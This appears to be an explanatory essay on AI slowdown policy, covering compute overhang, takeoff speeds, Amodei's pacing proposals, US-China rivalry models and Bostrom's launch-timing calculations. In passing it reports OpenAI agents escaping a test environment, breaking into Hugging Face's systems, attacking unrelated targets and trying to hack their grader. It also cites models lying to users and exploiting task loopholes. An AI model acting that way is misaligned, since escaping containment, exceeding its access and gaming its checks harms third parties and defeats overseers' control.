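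The argument also depends on chips continuing to improve during the delay. Advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain that spans several countries, so governments might find it easier to slow chip production than software research. A slowdown that covered chips as well as training would leave a much smaller overhang. Altman's critics noted that he was trying to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of compute. That is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of overhang, though he may have had other reasons for wanting more chips.

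### Trading a year now for half a year later

A participant in another forum discussion in 2023 suggested, as a plausible example and not a measurement, that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the overall timeline forward by only half a year. More impressive AI attracts money and researchers, but investors still need time to increase their spending, engineers to improve chips, newcomers to learn the field, and companies to build products, so these processes speed up by less than visible progress does.

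Suppose developers would normally reach some ability A at the start of 2027 and a dangerous ability B at the start of 2031. A burst of progress brings A forward to the start of 2026, but B only to the middle of 2030. The world loses twelve months before A and gains six months between A and B, when its models are more informative.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more valuable the later months are. Let E be the value of an early month, L the value of a late one, and a the fraction of the acceleration that carries through to the final date. Each month of acceleration loses one early month and gains 1 − a late months, so the change in value is

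(1 − a)L − E

This is positive only if L/E > 1/(1 − a). Late months must be worth more than twice as much as early ones if a = 0.5, and more than five times as much if a = 0.8. If a = 1, the acceleration cannot have a net benefit, because it adds no late months.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause, with the signs reversed. Suppose better chips and better methods each contribute half of AI progress, and a one-year pause stops work on methods while chips keep improving. When the pause ends, developers immediately gain half a year's progress from the new chips, so the final date is delayed by six months. The pause has added twelve months at the current level of ability and removed six later on, which is worthwhile if each later month is worth less than twice as much as a month now. If the pause also stopped chips from improving, it would delay the final date by the full year and remove no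 later months.

The person who made the half-year estimate thought that most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to the danger. That figure alone would strongly favor acceleration. But they said the gap was smaller on average, and concluded that faster progress had probably switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. They thought the world would probably have been better prepared if GPT-3 had existed in 2010, but that by 2023 early months had become too valuable to give up. They also thought it fairly likely that this last judgment would turn out to be wrong.

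Early months can also be valuable because later work builds on them. *Are short timelines actually bad?* cites an estimate that the technical safety field was growing by 28% a year. If that growth continued regardless of AI progress, reaching the danger six months sooner would leave the field about 12% smaller when it was needed. But if people were joining because AGI seemed close, faster progress would attract more researchers and could make up some of the loss. The post's guess is that most of the growth came from new safety jobs and university organising, and that AI progress had helped the university groups by giving students problems they could work on.

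Some evidence also counts against the half-year figure. In the same discussion, someone from the research group AI Impacts reported preliminary, unpublished work on the history of AI and other technologies. If an early advance only brings forward progress that would have happened later, progress should slow down after it. But the group found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That would put *a* close to 1 and remove most of the benefit of hurrying. The data were limited and the group had done no rigorous statistics, so the result is only a reason to doubt the half-year estimate.

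### How fast is a fast takeoff?

People who agree that AGI is close can still disagree sharply about the danger. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world, which means they expect a slow takeoff or none.

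She proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The baseline is the average pace in these fields over the past 20 years. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the baseline pace, the fields then made in each calendar year. The "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would score an average of ten.

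Cotra describes three views:

- **Fast takeoff:** AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months. It then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff:** AI still speeds up its own improvement, but only once it has also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. The world becomes unrecognisable within years.
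- **No takeoff:** Automating science speeds it up modestly, or merely prevents it from slowing down. The score stays close to one.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Someone who expects one has reason to worry about whether laws and institutions can keep up, as well as about a sudden loss of control.

The measure shows why takeoff speed affects so many other judgements. A country whose six-month lead in AI gives it a lead of centuries in weapons can probably impose its will on everyone else, whereas rivals can still respond if its lead in weapons is only six months. Cotra also thinks slowing down would be well worth it if it gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before dealing with that of 2200. Someone who expects no takeoff would see little need for that time and would mainly notice the delay to useful products.

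Cotra says that takeoff speed has always been central to the disagreement about AI risk. Takeoff speed probably does explain much of the disagreement, but her account of what less worried people believe is a suspicion rather than a survey result. Two people could both expect ten years' worth of progress each year and still disagree about whether alignment is easy. Her measure also gives little warning of a fast takeoff, because physical technology barely improves while the AI is becoming superhuman. A government that waited for the measure to rise might act only after superintelligence existed.

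Comparing forecasts is harder still because people mean different things by AGI. Cotra notes that those who expect it within a year or two are especially likely to have a milder version in mind. They will then seem to expect a slower takeoff, because they measure it from an earlier point. The same forecast can therefore fall in different cells of the table depending on how AGI is defined.

### When AI does the research

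The half-year estimate was based on the assumption that much of AI progress depends on things that change slowly. One of them, the supply of trained researchers, matters less as AI takes over research. If developers build an automated researcher a year early, it starts improving AI a year early, so most later advances may also come nearly a year sooner. At a = 0.9, late months would have to be worth more than ten times as much as early ones to justify the acceleration.

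How close *a* gets to 1 depends on which of Cotra's views is right. If software alone can drive a fast takeoff, few slow processes remain to delay the final date. If AI also has to automate factories and chip production, that work still takes time, and hurrying now could make the later takeoff longer.

Part of the overhang argument still holds even if software drives the takeoff, because a company's stock of chips limits how many automated researchers it can run. If that stock doubles every year, postponing the first automated researcher by a year lets twice as many start work on the first day. A pause just before automated researchers arrive could therefore make the takeoff steeper, unless it also limited chips or continued to restrict AI research afterwards.

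METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice the historical rate. This suggests that a year-long ban on large training runs could leave a bigger overhang than it would have in 2023 if AI could still be used to search for better methods, because those methods would build up faster. Christiano's proposal that companies stop improving their training algorithms is aimed directly at this problem.

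It is unclear how far this has gone. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". But people there still set research priorities, Fortune (2026) reports. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

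These developments also help to explain Altman's later support for going slower. In his 2023 statement, he already expected that developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". That year he also criticised an open letter calling for a pause because it missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, as Syzov (2026) recalls in *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту*. In July 2026, Altman said that AI companies might have to slow down so that society could adapt. By September, he was promising that OpenAI would begin without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. A person who wanted a short timeline and a slow takeoff could have favoured speed in 2023 and restraint in 2026 without contradiction.

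Other explanations are less flattering. The blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the 2023 statement to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise lets a company carry on as before until it decides that the threat is real. Altman's later position is some evidence that he meant what the statement said, although he changed his tone only after one of OpenAI's own models escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems.

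In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, which could rise as safety measures improved and human abilities grew. Such limits would deal with overhang, the accumulation of unused chips and methods, better than a simple pause. An overhang causes a jump only if developers can use all of it at once. It might still build up under the limits, but developers would release the extra capability in steps, with time to study each one.

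This works only if the limit applies to everything that makes AI more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which companies would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. But Kaplan points out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and still make its models more capable, so the takeoff would continue.

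## Whether slowing down helps when rivals do not

A slowdown by every AI developer gives everyone more time to prepare, but if only the most careful developer slows down, the first superintelligence may belong to whoever worried least about the danger.

People who object to slowing down because of rivals often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that slowing is bad even if every developer does it, because delaying AI's benefits would do more harm than the added safety would do good. Someone who believes this should oppose even a perfectly enforced treaty. The second is that slowing is impossible because no company or government could bring it about, in which case nobody would need to campaign against it. The third is only that slowing alone is bad, because a rival would take the lead. Someone who objects only on this ground has a reason to want such a treaty.

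### The rivalry argument

US President Donald Trump objects mainly to slowing alone. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, in September 2026 he refused to consider a slowdown because China would quickly catch up. He said the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Ravi Kumar S, the chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, also opposed a slowdown in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026), published in TIME. If China slowed by the same amount, however, the United States would be as far ahead as before, so Trump's argument does not count against a slowdown that both countries joined.

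Anthropic wants a slowdown but accepts much of this reasoning. It argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It has also said that a pause by one company would merely "change who the front-runner is" (quoted second-hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Its point was that such a pause would not produce the wider public deliberation that is missing.

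Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics still matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he adds, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. This weakens the rivalry argument somewhat, because the more decisive AI is, the more a country has to fear from its own systems as well as its rival's.

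### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He says a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

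Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was the acceleration of AI progress since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to developers' use of AI to build the next generation. The other was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

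These developments explain Amodei's urgency better than his timing. By his own argument, slowing became worthwhile once models were informative enough to study, which probably happened before the summer of 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) already cited well-documented cases of models lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Amodei could reply that progress was then slow enough for safety research to keep up, but his comparison with bacteria does not address the speed of progress.

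He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
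3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

The steps are meant to solve different parts of the rivalry problem. Evaluators make a company's promises credible to its competitors, an agreement among democracies keeps one cautious company from losing to the others, and global coordination addresses the rivalry with China. Developers would keep training new models throughout, but spend long enough on each one to make it safe.

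In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators, and would give the government ways to limit the pace of AI development. One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without any human understanding or intervention.

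Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is an argument against pausing unilaterally. The second applies to any pause, however many countries join, but a delay may only postpone the benefits, so the weight of this reason depends on how long the pause lasts and how much safety it gains. The third suggests that a complete halt is unnecessary. None of the three explains why a pause is infeasible. He came closer in remarks that EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports, saying that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but that he doubted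 such an agreement would last.

Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States can slow its rival as well as itself. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from obtaining smuggled chips or using chips remotely in foreign data centres. If these measures cut Chinese progress to 70% of its former speed, US companies could also slow to 70% without losing any of their lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues the US advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

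Mowshowitz agrees with both points, but is more critical of what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", the strategy of showing that a successful company can be responsible so that companies competing with it for staff and customers have to copy its practices. Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still influence the others, Mowshowitz sees little to justify speeding up the field by leading it.

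### How much time a lead can buy

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that it relies too little on international coordination. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The group thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown of the necessary length probably requires an agreement with China.

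Both sides could be right about what a short delay achieves. If an extra year cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 8%, it would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes, but few people would call 8% very small. The disagreement is partly about how quickly alignment research can progress and partly about how much remaining risk is acceptable.

A leader can use up its lead only once. Suppose that US developers are G months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts for G/(1 − s) months. During that time, the US developers make the progress that would normally have taken them sG/(1 − s) months. The extra preparation time is the difference:

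G/(1 − s) − sG/(1 − s) = G

If a leading developer slows down and its rival does not, the time it gains before the rival catches up equals its original lead, however much it slows. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. With a lead of that length, US developers could gain six months before China drew level, either by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for a year and making six months' progress.

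This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, which is probably too pessimistic. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of a leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both as reasons a leader may struggle to get far ahead. Slowing US companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too, because they would have fewer new models to copy.

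Let c be the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, and suppose that this part slows in proportion to American progress. The extra time then rises from G to G/(1 − c). A six-month lead gives a year if copying accounts for half of Chinese progress, and two years if it accounts for three-quarters. Ten years would require a share of 95%. The share would also fall as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have less to copy. Copying therefore makes a slowdown by the United States alone more useful than it first appears. Such a slowdown might gain the year or two that Amodei wants, but it is unlikely to gain the many years that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary.

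The group's own plan is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group's scenario *AI 2040* describes such a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, US developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

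Pausing first would make the American offer more believable, since a government that gives up part of its lead is plainly not just trying to trick its rival into stopping. But negotiations can take years, and the lead may last only months. A Chinese government that expected the United States to resume would gain by prolonging the talks until Chinese companies had caught up. The plan therefore needs a deadline, or at least a clear test for deciding that the talks have failed.

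### Is racing in a country's own interest?

People who make the rivalry argument usually treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters also argue that AGI's benefits are worth having early, that alignment research needs advanced models, and that a rapid burst of self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

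Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four assumptions at first and argue that racing is a mistake even so. They then question whether racing would really deliver a decisive advantage. Their payoffs for one country change as follows, with higher numbers being better for it:

| Outcome | Payoff on the racing view | Payoff after their revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
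| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The payoff is lower when both countries race because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence works only if each side could retaliate after being attacked. AI could help a country find its rival's submarines and missiles, or disable the systems that control them with swarms of autonomous weapons. Each side would then have more reason to strike first, or to treat an ambiguous warning as an attack. Faster military decisions would leave less time to correct a mistake.

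A country that wins the race to advanced AI may gain less than it expects. An AI system that could dominate rivals with today's technology might not dominate rivals who were only slightly behind, and keeping them far behind would be difficult. In 2025, AI companies could not reliably stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country that saw its rival about to gain permanent dominance might also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. A country that pulled ahead by letting AI improve itself very quickly might lose control of the AI and gain no advantage.

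Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does. Under their revised payoffs, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). Racing is therefore still a slightly better choice for a country that cannot influence its rival.

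Their case therefore depends on each country being able to influence the other. Suppose the rival holds back with probability q if this country does, and with probability p if this country races. Holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. If p is 20%, racing is worth 1.4, so holding back is better only if q is above about 47%. They warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so this threshold is just an illustration. But a government would still have to estimate how much its own restraint would change what its rival does.

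They think the influence is substantial. A country that races gives its rival reason to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. In 2025, they argued that no true race had started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Trump's later remarks suggest that this evidence is out of date, at least for the United States. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. Even then, racing might be wrong if human extinction would be much worse than living under a dominant rival.

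A country can also try to stop its rival by force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which major powers would sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, using cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles, so that fear of sabotage would keep everyone from trying. The threat could delay superintelligence, but researchers could still find better training methods and design better chips, and a mistaken belief that a rival had a secret data centre could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, backed by inspections to detect cheating and penalties that make it unprofitable.

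### What an agreement would have to cover

Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so, which could take decades. A deal between those two alone would not be enough, because they expect that without global enforcement the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They think other countries would join because of the two powers' influence and the offer of access to AI facilities. Countries that refused would face sanctions.

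The agreement would mainly limit how many arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could continue to use existing models. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would prohibit anyone from repeating that run.

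To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factories and inspect how their owners used them. The most computing power anyone could keep outside a monitored facility would be that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Such inspections are practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few factories make. Inspections would become harder as chips spread and developers learned to do more with fewer of them, so supporters have a reason to seek an agreement early.

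Since better methods would make smaller training runs more productive, the agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or undermined inspections. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, since a few researchers with an idea are much harder to find than a data centre. The draft relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would also restrict scientific work in democracies, and a government could abuse the powers it needed to enforce it.

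The draft acknowledges other drawbacks. People would give up some benefits of more advanced AI, inspectors might learn sensitive secrets, technology companies and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would surrender its technological lead. The draft accepts these drawbacks on the grounds that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. It also says that no government yet has the political will to sign such a treaty. This is evidence that an agreement is politically out of reach for now, but not that slowing down is impossible. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House had already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development, but the two governments can evidently cooperate on some AI risks while competing.

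### Distrust of those who would set the pace

Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September proposal for an AI slowdown. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to TechRadar, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook".

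The technology policy observer Xiang Ligang said Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and models and openly seeks to widen the American lead, even though he accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic also competes with Chinese models that anyone can download. Americans made similar criticisms. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Shultz accuses Amodei of "agitating for an AI Cold War" while denying it.

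Containment and cooperation can be part of the same strategy. Restrictions on China's access to chips would let US companies slow down without being overtaken, and might give China a reason to negotiate if Washington offered to lift them. But they may also convince China that the real aim is to keep it behind, which would give it more reason to develop its own chips and less reason to accept inspections. From Beijing's perspective, matching a US slowdown that preserves the American lead would mean staying in second place permanently. The Chinese criticisms are mostly about these unequal terms, and they don't show whether Beijing would accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

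Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to companies running the slowdown. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf says the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself.

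Karpf's main example is the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because a government requires them and can impose severe penalties. He also sees a problem with pay. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

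This is an argument for government regulation rather than against slowing down, and Amodei's proposals partly address it. In his September essay, he called on governments to require evaluators at other leading companies. In the November essay, he asked for a law that would apply to all of these companies and let the government block dangerous training as well as public releases. Lifland expects serious problems with that power but supports it because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. A law could give evaluators the authority Karpf says they lack, but they would still depend on the industry unless the law also settled who paid them and whether they could later work for the companies they had inspected.

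## Models that weigh lives saved sooner against the risk of extinction

Even if every developer agreed to slow down, they would still have to decide for how long. Extra time may make superintelligence safer, but about 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, the cures would come too late for everyone who died during the delay. Several philosophers and economists have built mathematical models that compare this loss with the risk of extinction.

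The models' answers depend heavily on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, which makes extinction about as bad as the deaths of eight billion people. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, which makes extinction far worse because it prevents every later generation.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts the person-affecting view, which surprised readers who knew him for his work on existential risk and the far future. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play stays safe. He writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only later and one at a time.

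### Now or never

His simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

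(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold is high because the assumed gain is large. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The calculation shows only that average life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he has told readers that describing it that way would be highly misleading. A 4% chance of living 1,400 years has a higher average than a certain 40 years, but few people would give up the 40 years for it. The model also leaves out the option of waiting. A patient whose operation would probably be fatal today, but much safer in ten years, should not have it today merely because that is better than never having it.

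### How long to wait

The next model allows a launch at any time t. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at launch, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−kt), where p₀ is the risk today and k is the speed of safety progress. Expected remaining years of life are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

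The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting, the risk at launch falls by kp, which is worth kp/m₁ years of life, and people also live one more ordinary year. But a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

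kp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If today's risk is below p*, the best wait is zero. Otherwise it is ln(p₀/p*)/k years. This matches the formula in Bostrom's appendix, t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r is his symbol for k.

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is a little over nine years. Starting from 20%, it is about eight months. Other speeds of safety progress give these results for a 50% starting risk:

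| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch (p*) | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is short if progress in reducing the risk is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it only from 50% to 49.5%, while 2.5% of people die. If it falls by 90% a year, researchers remove nearly all of it within two years, so waiting longer gains little. When the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is less than ten years at any rate of progress. The best wait is much longer only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, and the launch would still have a 69% chance of killing everyone.

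In this model's main example, replacing the 1,400-year lifespan with an infinite one would raise p* only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because once the possible gain in lifespan is very large, the aim is simply to maximise the chance of living to receive it. The model therefore does not support the objection, made by some readers, that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary and that a million years would have favoured launching immediately in almost every case.

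The constant death rate matters much more. A rate of 2.5% a year implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. People alive today have an average of 40 years left, but only about 0.75% die each year, rather than one in 40, because most are far from old age. Using the real rate in the formula lengthens the wait in the main example from nine years to 20. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the right answer is somewhere in between, but the model greatly overstates how many people would die in the first decade of delay.

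### What moves the date

Bostrom then adds several complications. The table shows their effect on the main example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, at a discount rate of 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | 6.7 years |
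| The same, and people are moderately averse to risk | About 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, while the risk of dying at launch is close. But it can shorten the wait if superintelligence would also make life much better, since an impatient person dislikes postponing the improvement. Making life after superintelligence twice as good cuts the best wait from 11.3 years to 6.7 with discounting, but barely shortens it, to 9.2 years, without discounting. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, the best wait would be more than three years, because people would want to be reasonably sure of surviving to enjoy it.

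Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although on average they would live just as long as if they declined. To represent this, the model uses x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) as the value of x years of life, so each extra year adds less than the one before. The value γ = 0.26 comes from research in health economics.

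The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the basic model, someone who expects to live eight more years should want to launch immediately at a 50% risk, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait about 13 years. The old, the sick and the poor tend to have less time left and less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch date forward.

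This depends on who counts as badly off. If 70 years make a full life and later years add little, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, so the best launch date is later. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, arguing that extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the life they have, but it is little evidence about whether a 900th year would be worth as much as a 30th.

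### Fast before AGI, slow after it

The models so far assume that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

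The same number of people die during a year of delay whenever it happens, so the delay should come when it reduces the risk most. If research cuts a 50% risk by 10% a year before AGI but by 70% in the first year after, a year's delay would lower the risk to 45% before AGI or to 15% after it. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after AGI lasts between a few months and a few years. If developers can also speed up the period before AGI, it is often best to do so. In one case where AGI would normally be five years away, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

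The strategy relies on that burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than derives. It also requires that people can hold back a finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment, and a more capable system might do so before anyone decided to launch it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. If deployment is gradual, or the system can escape, the safest time to delay may be before AGI is built rather than after.

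A fixed pause is also less useful than one whose length depends on what researchers find. In his model of testing, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test at the very start would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80%. The best policy is to launch soon after encouraging results and keep working after bad ones. This policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to let a bad result delay them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be.

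### How a pause can backfire

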